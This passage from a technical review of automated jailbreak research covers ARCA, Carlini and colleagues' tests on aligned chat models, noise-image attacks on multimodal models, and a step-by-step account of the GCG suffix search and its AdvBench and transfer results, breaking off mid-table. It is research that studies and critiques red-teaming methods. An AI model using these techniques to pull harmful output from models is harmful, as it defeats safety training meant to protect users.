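Prompts found on GPT-J were more natural than those found on GPT-2, even when the search objective had no term for fluent wording. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 prompts for each length from two to eight tokens and measured their perplexity with GPT-3, a much larger model. The average log-perplexity was lower for GPT-J at every length, by 0.6 to 5 points. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that auditing will give more useful results as models improve, though a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

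To test whether prompts transfer between models, the researchers took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic comments and gave them to the davinci-002 version of GPT-3. Half of the prompts produced the same first token as in GPT-2, 4% produced the identical comment, and 21% produced text that the researchers judged toxic.

Some of the behaviour clearly carries over, but the study has no control group of ordinary or random prompts. The search for fixed outputs didn't require prompts to be harmless, and a random sample in the paper's appendix includes several prompts with swear words or slurs. The 21% therefore doesn't show how often GPT-3 turns a harmless prompt into toxic text.

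### What a failed search means

ARCA can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but it can't prove that none exists, and Jones and colleagues leave this problem open. This is a serious limitation for a tool meant to inform release decisions, because a developer would most like to know that a dangerous behaviour is absent. An unsuccessful search can be misleading. For example, AutoPrompt found no harmless prompts that GPT-2 or GPT-J completed with a toxic output, even though such prompts exist.

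In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) later studied how to recover a model's input from its output. They note that a search can also fail because the input has a different length from the one tried, and they propose using past performance to estimate how likely a search is to miss an input. With access to output probabilities, their method SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs to a small 33-million-parameter model within 1,000 steps. If it fails on a new output, they conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token input produced it.

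That figure is the chance that the search finds an input if one exists. The chance that none exists after a failed search also depends on how likely an input was beforehand. Suppose an auditor had good reason to think a four-token input was 90% likely to exist. A search with a 90% detection rate would then fail 19% of the time, 10% because there is no input and 9% because the search missed it. After a failure, the chance that an input exists is still 9/19, or about 47%. The estimate also assumes the input being sought is as easy to find as a random one.

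Skapars and colleagues also compared SODA with ARCA and other methods at similar running times. SODA is a continuous relaxation that pulls its adjustable numbers back towards zero and restarts regularly. Given the probabilities for one output token, it recovered the exact input in 79.5% of cases, compared with 14.1% for PEZ and 10.1% for ARCA. Given only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% and ARCA 1.6%. Recovering the exact input is a stricter test than ARCA's original task, which accepts any prompt that produces the output, so ARCA's low scores don't contradict the earlier results. The comparison suggests, though, that better searches could find inputs that ARCA misses.

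Finding a failure through search reveals little about how often it will occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by estimating how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so a test with 1,000 queries can support a forecast for 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries, which would be a problem if ARCA's prompts were used, because few users would type them.

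### Auditing without gradients

Jones and colleagues also note that ARCA needs white-box access and that the auditor has to fix the lengths of the prompt and output in advance. They add that it can't search for failures that don't show up in a single prompt and output, such as those that develop over a conversation.

Later auditing methods often avoid these limits by having one language model write the prompts for another. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), which ARCA co-author Jacob Steinhardt also worked on, trains an "investigator" model to write prompts that elicit either an exact string or a behaviour described in words. The description replaces $\phi$, so the auditor no longer has to express the behaviour as scores for individual tokens.

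*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) works on both the input and the output, as ARCA does, but without gradients. An auditing model holds three-turn conversations with the target and revises its strategy based on how earlier ones scored. To steer the output, the method computes the target's next-token log-probabilities with and without an added instruction to show the behaviour, then adds the two sets together. The sum favours tokens that are likely in both cases. ARCA's joint objective similarly combines a score for the behaviour with the output's probability under the model.

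The main test measured whether Qwen3.5-4B encourages self-harm, with a judging model rating how strongly each conversation showed the behaviour. The average rating rose from 51%, for the best of eight ordinary conversations, to 100%. Two gradient-free methods that searched for the user's message token by token reached only 31.7% and 33.5%, less than sampling a few ordinary conversations achieved. These ratings come from steered outputs, so they show what the model could plausibly say rather than what it usually says.

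### Who benefits from an audit

A tool that finds a model's failures can help attackers as well as developers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that transparency and the chance to fix problems before release outweigh the risk. They add that ARCA's findings could give developers a reason to postpone an unsafe release.

The need for white-box access supports the paper's argument in the case of closed models, which only the developer can search directly. It doesn't protect open models, because attackers have the same access as developers and a released copy can't be recalled. Transfer weakens the argument further. If prompts found on GPT-2 help outside auditors test GPT-3, they also help outside attackers.

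Skapars and colleagues see the same tension in recovering inputs. SODA found six hidden triggers that someone had deliberately trained into a model, which is useful to a developer checking for tampering. It also recovered 139 tokens of private information from artificial conversations, including parts of passwords, although this was less than 1% of the private tokens in the data. They advise developers to limit access to output probabilities, which makes recovery much harder but not impossible.

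## Why the older searches failed on chat models

In their original papers, the searches described so far ran mostly on classifiers, small dialogue models and GPT-2, which nobody had trained to refuse anything. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two of them, ARCA and GBDA, on a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. Both nearly always failed. That could mean that the training had made the model robust or that the searches were poor, and the paper is valuable mainly for how it distinguishes between these explanations.

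### Attacking from inside a conversation

A chat application puts a marker before each message to show whose turn it is. Users control only the text of their own messages. After the latest one, the application adds a marker that opens the model's turn, and the reply begins there. If the attacker's string is $X$, the model generates

$$\text{Gen}(P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post})$$

where $\|$ joins pieces of text, and the attacker can't change $P_{pre}$ or $P_{post}$.

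In the original ARCA experiments, the search controlled every token before the output, which is much easier than working with a chat model, where role markers separate the prompt from the reply. GPT-2 continues "guinea" with "pig" because the two words often appear together, and a marker between them would probably stop it from doing so.

Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a chosen toxic word or phrase appeared anywhere in the reply, but their search only tried to make the reply begin with that text. One forward pass gives the probability of a fixed opening, whereas checking a whole reply means generating it token by token. Targeting the opening was good enough because a model that began with something harmful tended to continue that way.

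The conversations came from Open Assistant, a collection of exchanges between a person and an assistant, and each was cut off after a random number of rounds. The targets were one to three tokens long and came from the toxic comments used to test ARCA. Each attack could use 30 tokens, placed either before the user's question ("distant") or after it ("nearby").

| Model | ARCA, distant | GBDA, distant | ARCA, nearby | GBDA, nearby |
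|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

Only Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA, had any alignment training. The exact version is somewhat uncertain because the paper's appendix links to StableVicuna, a related chatbot trained with human feedback.

In the nearby setting, ARCA's success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, so Vicuna's extra training seems to have helped it resist the attack. But in the distant setting, ARCA did worse on LLaMA than on Vicuna. LLaMA had no alignment to protect it, so something else must have made the search fail there, perhaps the longer stretch of text between the attacker's tokens and the reply.

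The success rates on GPT-2, 67% and 84%, are well above the figure of under 40% in ARCA's original tests. Carlini and colleagues say that the added marker makes success rates much lower than in those tests, which is true of Vicuna but not of GPT-2. In the newer tests ARCA could use 30 tokens, compared with at most eight before, and the target could appear anywhere in the reply.

The loose definition of success also included a few doubtful cases. One Vicuna reply contained the requested swearing, followed by an explanation that it was a joke. Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten such replies in the sample they read, so the true success rates are probably only a little lower than the reported ones.

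### The searches that Carlini and colleagues left out

Carlini and colleagues didn't test HotFlip or universal triggers, on the grounds that ARCA generalises and outperforms them. They didn't report results for AutoPrompt either. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, later filled much of this gap. It uses a classifier to judge whether the model tried to do what the request asked, even if it did it badly. These are the success rates in percent:

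| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 0.8 | 24.3 |
| GBDA | 1.4 | 19.0 |
| PEZ | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| Universal triggers | 4.5 | 19.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.3 | 56.3 |

On Vicuna, three of the four searches did worse than sending the request unaltered. The fourth, AutoPrompt, did far better, so not all the older searches fail on chat models. Its results may partly reflect later work, though, because *HarmBench* adapted some of the methods it tested using ideas from the stronger attack of July 2023. The benchmark left out ARCA because the published code gave poor results for targets longer than a few tokens.

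Vicuna also complied with about a quarter of the plain requests. The version tested was later than the one available in June 2023, but the result suggests that Vicuna was never a very demanding test of alignment.

### Robust model or weak attack?

In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, the slides for a talk on this work, Carlini (2023) says that either the attack is bad or the alignment worked. The success rates alone can't show which explanation is correct.

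Researchers who study image classifiers had run into this problem many times. Someone would propose a defence and show that existing attacks failed against it, and then a better attack would break it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed first testing the attack on a model that can certainly be fooled.

Zimmermann and colleagues kept all of the defended classifier except its last layer. For a given picture, they trained a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies from copies altered as much as the attacker was allowed, so that some pictures within the attacker's reach got a different label from the original. If an attack can't find any of those pictures, it is too weak for its failure to count as evidence that the defence works. Of 13 published defences, 11 had relied on attacks that failed this test. Other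 researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

They compare a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) introduced a version that doesn't alter the model. This version searches a small slice of the possible inputs on a grid and checks whether a gradient attack finds the same weak spots. On an undefended image classifier, the gradient attack with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On a classifier with a defence that makes gradients hard to follow, it found 86% of such images, while the grid search found 95%. The weak spots remained, and the defence had mainly made them harder to find with a gradient.

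### Searching where a solution is known to exist

Carlini and colleagues adapted the grid search to text. Their test works as follows:

1. Take a short passage from Wikipedia, such as one ending in "Barack".
2. Put many different strings of a fixed length in front of it, and record what GPT-2 outputs after each one. If there are too many possible strings to try, use a random sample of a million.
3. Keep the passage if the output is nearly always the same but occasionally changes. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama". But if the text in front is "The first name [", the likely continuation is a closing bracket.
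4. Make the rarest output the target. In the published tests, about one string in a million produces it.
5. Give the attack the same passage, the target and the same number of tokens to fill. It passes if it finds any string that produces the target, whether or not it's the one found in step 2.

If the attack fails, the attack itself is at fault. The researchers know a solution exists because they have already run the model on one. Alignment can't explain the failure either, since GPT-2 isn't aligned and the target is usually something as harmless as a bracket.

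More than one string can also make the attack succeed. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token strings. If one in a million works, there are about 2,500 solutions, and vastly more among longer strings.

Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of tests, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and averaged the results. When the pass rates proved very low, they also gave the attacks up to ten times as many tokens as the brute-force search had used.

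| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as brute force | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The paper lists brute force at 100% because the tests include only targets that brute force had already reached. Brute force also had up to a million tries. With the settings from its original paper, ARCA would check about 32,000 strings in a 20-token search, and the same number of random guesses would reach a one-in-a-million target about 3% of the time. So ARCA is probably better than guessing, but it still misses most of the solutions.

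### How much the test proves

Given this result, Vicuna's low rates offer little reassurance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some string would make Vicuna produce a certain insult. If ARCA finds such strings 11.1% of the time when they exist, a failed search should lower that estimate only to about 47%.

That calculation assumes that ARCA does as well on Vicuna as on Carlini and colleagues' test, but nobody has checked this. They used only GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, so their test can't show whether alignment makes existing solutions harder to find. Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, planted their solutions in the defended models.

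The test also can't show that a successful attack on an aligned model exists. A solution is guaranteed in the test because the target is text that GPT-2 has already produced. There was no such guarantee for a harmful reply from Vicuna, and a model could in principle be trained so well that no string of 30 tokens would get a particular reply from it. The test does show that ARCA and GBDA were too weak to tell such a model from a vulnerable one.

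The pass rates also depend heavily on how rare the targets are. ARCA made GPT-2 produce toxic text in 84% of cases in the nearby setting, yet passed only 11.1% of these tests on the same model. Carlini and colleagues say that future attacks should at least pass the tests before being considered reliable. That requirement is sensible when a failed attack is used as evidence of safety. A successful attack doesn't need to meet it, because a harmful reply proves the model vulnerable however the attacker found the prompt.

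### The same models with images

Some chat models also accept pictures. A vision network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another component converts these into vectors that the language model processes alongside the embeddings of the user's words. Every step is continuous, so a backward pass can run from the model's reply to the pixels, and the attacker never has to round anything to a real token.

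Carlini and colleagues started with an image of random noise and adjusted it by ordinary gradient steps until the model produced the toxic target. The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, one of them trained with human feedback.

The contrast is clearest for MiniGPT-4, which uses Vicuna with unchanged weights as its language model. Text attacks had succeeded on Vicuna at most 8% of the time. LLaVA is a weaker comparison because its developers trained Vicuna further when they added vision, which could have weakened its alignment.

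The changes to the images were small. The average distance between the starting image and the altered one, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, was 0.86 for LLaVA, between 2.5 and 2.7 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 3.91 changes each colour value by about 0.01. The distances for the other models were only about three to four and a half times LLaVA's, although the paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable.

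The attacks also produced more than single toxic words. When asked for a nasty letter to a neighbour, the models normally wrote a polite complaint about noise, but with an altered image they wrote pure abuse. MiniGPT-4 also answered a question it had previously refused, about getting away with a violent crime. Its advice was poor, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the model's limited ability.

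### The conjecture about text

From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". Their reasons were that some input vectors make the models produce harmful text, and that the text searches of the time missed solutions known to exist.

Neither reason is enough to establish the conclusion. An image supplies vectors that needn't match any token, which gives the attacker far more freedom than text does, so a successful image attack is incomplete evidence for the conjecture. In He and Glass's relaxation, none of the successful vectors still worked after rounding, although real text that produced the normal replies did exist. The failure of a rounded solution is therefore poor evidence against the conjecture.

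In July 2023, a month after the June paper, Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and his co-author Milad Nasr, reported a text search that worked reliably on Vicuna. The result also undercut Carlini and colleagues' expectation in June that their attacks would do little harm in the short term. They had reasoned that the attacks needed white-box access, so they wouldn't apply directly to commercial models such as GPT-4, and that anyone wanting harmful text from an open model could just use the unaligned version.

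It is still hard to tell whether an attack fails because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that searching over text remains extremely inefficient and close to random search. They write that the strongest attacks on image classifiers come from white-box optimisation, while the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also takes the weakness of automatic attacks as a sign that current tests overestimate robustness. Since then, algorithms written by *Claudini*'s AI agents have clearly beaten the best published searches on several tasks, so some of the inefficiency came from the methods rather than from text itself.

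Small differences in an attack's code can change how safe a model appears. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) ran variants of the July 2023 attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing details such as whether the search excluded control tokens. The measured success rates differed by up to 14%.

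## GCG: testing swaps at every position

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, is a small modification of AutoPrompt. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues used it to find suffixes that, when added to a user's request, made chat models comply where they would normally refuse. Earlier papers had used very similar ideas. Zou and colleagues attributed the attack's reliability to combining a well-chosen target string with a search that considers the whole suffix at once, and then optimising a single suffix for many requests.

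### A target that agrees to the request

The search needs a target string whose probability it can raise. Zou and colleagues rejected using a complete harmful answer as the target for two reasons. First, a request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes may be improbable for a given model even if others are not. Second, an answer fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many.

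The target is only the opening of a reply that agrees to the request, made up of "Sure, here is" and a rewording of the request. For a harmless request such as "Write a poem about rain", the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability, and the model generates the rest of the reply on its own.

Restating the request makes the target longer and harder to reach. In the earlier attacks with images, targeting the first word alone had often been enough. But with text, the search could lower the loss on "Sure" by finding a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke instead, so the model would agree but only tell a joke.

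An agreeing opening is often enough because a language model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own reply. Text that begins by promising instructions usually goes on to give them. Safety training could in principle counteract this throughout the reply, but a review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), argues that it mainly changes the first few tokens. After a long enough opening, the trained model's predictions closely resemble those of the model before safety training, which continues whatever text it is given. The models of the time also rarely corrected themselves after a bad start.

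People writing jailbreaks by hand had already exploited this by telling the model to start its reply with "Sure". Zou and colleagues describe that approach as only marginally successful, since the model can ignore the instruction. GCG instead searches for tokens that make the opening probable.

### One step of the search

In the main experiments, the suffix has 20 tokens and the request stays fixed. Each step works as follows:

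1. Run the model forward and backward on the request, the suffix and the target. This gives a gradient for the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best linear estimates. With 20 positions, the candidate set contains 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random. Each draw picks a position, then one of that position's candidates.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 new strings, which differ from the current suffix by one token, to get the true loss.
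5. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start again.

In symbols, the candidates for position $i$ are

$$\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\bigl(-\nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})\bigr)$$

where $k$ is 256 and $e_{x_i}$ is the one-hot vector at that position. The minus sign is there because the search wants the loss to fall. As in AutoPrompt, the ranking leaves out HotFlip's term for the current token. Comparisons between positions happen only in step 4, where the search uses true losses.

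The 512 draws can include repeats, so on average they cover about 487 different swaps, slightly less than a tenth of the candidate set. A run of 500 steps takes 256,000 exact checks, fewer than the about 640,000 needed to test every single-token change once.

In the published pseudocode, as in ARCA's, step 5 keeps the best of the new strings even if the old one was better. This lets the search move on from a string that no single swap improves, but it can also make the result worse.

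### What changes from AutoPrompt

At each step, AutoPrompt first picks one position and computes the exact loss only for swaps there, whereas GCG does so for swaps across the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change" and were surprised by how much it mattered.

GCG gains most over AutoPrompt when some positions have much more room for improvement than others. Suppose that 50 of the 5,120 candidate swaps would lower the loss, and all 50 are at the same position. AutoPrompt can find one only when it is working on that position, which is one step in 20. GCG's 512 random draws include at least one of them in more than 99% of steps. If the 50 swaps were spread evenly over the suffix, both methods would find an improvement at nearly every step.

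The paper's comparison also favours GCG because GCG tested about twice as many different strings with the same number of forward passes. Both methods ran with 512 checks per step and 256 candidates per position. AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step, so it had at most 256 different swaps to test, and at least half of its checks must have been repeats.

That probably accounts for only part of the difference. In the equal-computation tests in *Claudini*, AutoPrompt ended with an average loss of 9.24, compared with GCG's 4.43, and GCG did better on all five models. ARCA, which also works on one position at a time, had an average loss of 7.11. However, it beat GCG on both Gemma models, with a loss of 1.28 against GCG's 1.78 on the smaller one and 3.75 against 5.04 on the larger. Its results on the larger model varied widely. On some models, ARCA's averaged gradients can evidently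 make up for its narrower search. Zou and colleagues had suggested a version of ARCA that tests every position.

### One suffix for many requests

The search above finds a suffix for one request. To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up gradients and losses over several requests, much as Wallace and colleagues averaged gradients over a batch of film reviews. Each request $j$ has its own target, which restates that request, and therefore its own loss $\mathcal{L}_j$. The suffix $p$ is the same for all of them. With $m_c$ requests in play, the candidates for position $i$ are

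$$\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \nabla_{e_{p_i}} \mathcal{L}_j\Bigr)$$

The search clips each request's gradient to a length of 1 before adding them. Otherwise, a request whose gradient was ten times as long as the others' would largely determine the candidates. The search then draws 512 swaps as before and keeps the one with the lowest total loss over the $m_c$ requests.

The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the start, probably because 25 requests at once give conflicting guidance on how to improve a poor starting suffix. Starting with one also takes less compute, because a step with 25 requests needs 12,800 exact checks.

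The same sums can run over several models if they share a tokenizer. A one-hot gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary, so the entries refer to the same tokens in each model and the program can add them. Embedding gradients can't be added this way, because each model arranges its embeddings differently. Zou and colleagues used this method to optimise a suffix on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna together, hoping it would also work on models outside the search.

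A swap can lower the average loss even when it makes the hardest request harder. For example, if the losses on three requests go from 1.0, 1.0 and 3.0 to 0.1, 0.1 and 3.3, the average drops from 1.67 to 1.17. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) identifies the averaged loss as an unreliable guide for this kind of search and proposes a loss that concentrates on the difficult requests. It also argues that GCG and its successors use too much of their computation following one greedy path and too little exploring other suffixes.

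### The results on AdvBench

To measure the attack, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which became a standard test set for jailbreaks. The first of its two parts contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, averaging 16 tokens. An attack succeeds if the model outputs the target string exactly. The second part contains 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions, and the model only has to make a reasonable attempt to comply, which can take human judgement to decide. The researchers generated both lists with an uncensored language model, using handwritten examples.

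The researchers attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta with more thorough safety training. They used the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviours, with a separate search for each. For the strings, the 20 tokens made up the user's whole message. For the behaviours, they followed the instruction as a suffix. The researchers also optimised one universal suffix per model on 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 others. The table gives success rates in percent:

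| Test | Model | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | Vicuna | 88 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact strings | Llama-2 | 57 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Single behaviours | Vicuna | 99 | 95 | 11 | 4 |
| Single behaviours | Llama-2 | 56 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal suffix, behaviours used in the search | Vicuna | 100 | 96 | 4 | 4 |
| Universal suffix, behaviours used in the search | Llama-2 | 88 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
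| Universal suffix, new behaviours | Vicuna | 98 | 98 | 3 | 6 |
| Universal suffix, new behaviours | Llama-2 | 84 | 35 | 1 | 0 |

AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG at eliciting harmful behaviours from Vicuna, and the two tied on new behaviours. This fits the earlier doubts about Vicuna as a test of alignment. It also means that AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, could already jailbreak a chat model once it had a suitable target, so much of the paper's success came from targeting an opening in which the model agrees to the request. Carlini and colleagues' failed attacks a month earlier had targeted short toxic phrases instead.

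GCG's search step made the most difference on exact strings and on Llama-2. Small differences between searches matter more on exact strings, because one wrong token spoils the match. If a search gets each token of a 16-token string right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets the whole string right 61% of the time. At 90% per token, that falls to 19%.

On Llama-2, the universal suffix worked on 84% of behaviours that the search had never seen, but suffixes made for one behaviour at a time worked on only 56%. This is surprising, because a tailored suffix would be expected to do better. However, a universal search gets far more exact checks per step once it has added more requests, and a suffix that has to work with 25 different targets can't depend on the peculiarities of one. Luck may also have played a part. The 84% comes from a single suffix, and another run might have found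 a better or worse one, whereas the 56% summarises 100 separate searches.

PEZ and GBDA used much less computation than the other two methods. Each optimised 16 strings in parallel for 500 steps, or 8,000 forward and backward passes, compared with GCG's 256,000 exact checks. The test they failed here was therefore not quite fair, but they also did far worse than GCG in *Claudini*'s tests.

One of the universal suffixes contained a phrase that reads like an instruction to repeat the request and begin with "Sure", which nearly describes the target. This phrase emerged even though the search started from an arbitrary string and had no preference for readable text. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such phrases appeared more often when they combined several requests and models, though many suffixes had little discernible structure.

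They also asked why nobody had tried such a simple method before. They answered that research on attacking text models had concentrated on fooling classifiers, where succeeding with a string of junk proves very little. Searching for any string that would draw out dangerous content made sense only once chat models were capable of producing it and developers had trained them to withhold it.

### When the model agrees but doesn't answer

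GCG's loss measures only how probable the target opening of the reply is. A reply can begin with "Sure, here is" and still contain nothing harmful, so the search can reach its target without achieving the attacker's aim.

In the Meta paper *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) studied how often this happens. They ran GCG on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, using 50 AdvBench requests, and labelled 800 replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic and realistic. By that standard, about 90% of the attacks on each model failed.

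When an attack failed, Llama-2 usually refused. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but its replies nearly always stopped after the opening or gave an answer that didn't fulfil the request. One reply to a violent request gave advice on sowing seeds, based on the gardening sense of a verb in the request.

Zhu and colleagues found that suffixes with a lower loss didn't succeed more often, so the loss isn't a good measure of the attacker's aim. Refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and off-topic replies took their place, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. The researchers then removed the search by writing the agreeing opening into the model's reply themselves and letting the model continue, which makes the loss zero by construction. Refusals disappeared, but most replies still failed. The problem therefore lies in the target, and a better search for the same target wouldn't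 solve it.

Zhu and colleagues also object that the fixed wording makes the search needlessly hard. Llama-3, for example, rarely begins a reply with "Sure", so GCG has to overcome the model's usual style as well as its safety training. When the researchers chose targets to suit each model, success rates rose on all four. GCG's low success rates with the original target are therefore poor evidence that these models are robust.

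Restating the request in the target is meant to keep the reply on topic, but it doesn't always work. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used GCG to optimise a universal suffix for each of three models on 25 harmful requests. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, agreed to help and then wrote about Marvel characters or fitness. Their replies averaged 0.049 and 0.026 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The suffix for Llama-3.1-8B was only moderately effective, but it worked almost as well on new requests, where it scored 0.281, as on those used in the search, where it scored 0.286.

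Changing the loss may not stop the model from refusing. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a search for prompts that make a list of standard refusal phrases improbable, without specifying what the model should say instead. Llama-2 responded in mock-Shakespearean English that avoided the listed phrases but still refused the requests.

For behaviours, this means that a low loss is only a sign that an attack may have worked, so someone still has to read the reply or have another model judge it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) likewise notes that the suffix with the lowest loss isn't guaranteed to produce a jailbreak. This doesn't undermine the exact-string results, where success means that the model output the whole target.

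### Later measurements on open models

Published success rates for GCG vary widely, even on the same model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects figures for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench that range from 23.7% to 88%, and suggests that the randomness of the search may explain the spread. But the figures also measure different things. The 88% is the universal suffix's success rate on the 25 behaviours used to find it. When Zou and colleagues searched separately for each behaviour, they got 56%. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) also searched separately for each request in *Beyond Suffixes* and got 40%, counting only replies that GPT-4 gave the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale. Zhu and colleagues got 13%, using a still stricter standard and requests that were among the most harmful in AdvBench.

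Llama-2's weights are the same in all of these studies, so its robustness can't have changed. The success rates depend on the model, the choice of requests, the definition of success and the details of the search.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of the definition directly by scoring the same attacks in two ways. The older method counts a reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The newer one asks GPT-4o whether the reply is harmful. These are the average success rates over ten runs, in percent:

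| Model and requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | – | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, coding | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, coding | – | 12.3 |

Checking for refusal phrases inflated the success rates by 17 to 31 percentage points. The method didn't work at all on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before answering, because the model's reasoning rarely contains such phrases. Automatic judges also make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that one widely used type of judge gave GCG a success rate of nearly 40% on Gemma-2, compared with 10% according to their own labels.

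GPT-4o wrote the coding requests, which asked for harmful programs. According to the GPT-4o judge, these requests succeeded more often than AdvBench's instructions on every model. Tan and colleagues suggest that models are worse at recognising harmful intent in a programming task.

They also conclude that larger models resist GCG better. Their data can't really establish this, because the three models come from different developers and differ in much besides size. The searches were also small, with 100 exact checks per step for 200 steps, less than 8% of the 2023 budget. A longer search might do better than the 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Success rates also vary widely among models of similar size. Eddoubi and colleagues tested five models with about 7 billion parameters each, and their success rates with the standard suffix were 11% on a DeepSeek model, 40% on Llama-2, 45% on Qwen2.5, 91% on Vicuna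 and 94% on Mistral.

Researchers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) suggests that GCG works much less well on quantized models, possibly because the rounding makes the gradients less accurate. If that is right, a test on a quantized copy could make the original model look safer than it is.

### Before the request or after it

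GCG normally puts its tokens after the request by convention. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this choice by running the same search with the tokens in front. The position might matter because these models process text from left to right, so the request can affect how they process a suffix but not a prefix.

Whether prefixes or suffixes worked better depended on the model. Across 100 AdvBench requests, prefixes did better on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%) and suffixes did better on Mistral (94% against 71%). Suffixes led by less on Vicuna and Llama-2, and the rates on the DeepSeek model were 10% and 11%.

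Eddoubi and colleagues then moved each finished string to the other end of the request and counted the attack as successful if it worked in either place. The largest gain was on Vicuna, where the success rate for prefixes rose from 83% to 99%. In six of the ten combinations of model and original placement, the extra attempt added at most one percentage point. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed position underestimate the risk, which is true in the sense that a real attacker can try both. But two attempts will nearly always succeed more often than one, and the study didn't compare moving the string with another kind of second attempt, such as a suffix from a fresh search.

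The study also offers evidence about why the strings work. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Earlier research had found that when a suffix attack succeeds, the start of the reply draws heavily on the suffix in the model's later layers, apparently at the expense of the request. Eddoubi and colleagues saw the same pattern with suffixes. With successful prefixes, however, most layers still gave more attention to the request, and only some early layers gave more to the prefix. A string can therefore get past a model's refusal without dominating its attention in the later layers.

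## Found strings on other models and against defences

GCG threatens commercial chatbots mainly through transfer, because their developers usually keep the weights secret. Some strings found with older methods had already transferred. The GPT-2 trigger worked on a larger version of the model, and some of ARCA's prompts worked on GPT-3. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues reported transfer to the leading chatbots of the time.

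### The 2023 results on commercial models

They used three suffixes, each optimised on 25 harmful behaviours. Two came from separate runs on the two sizes of Vicuna. The third came from a run that added two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. A fourth string joined the three together. The table gives success rates in percent on 388 behaviours that the searches hadn't used:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
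|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
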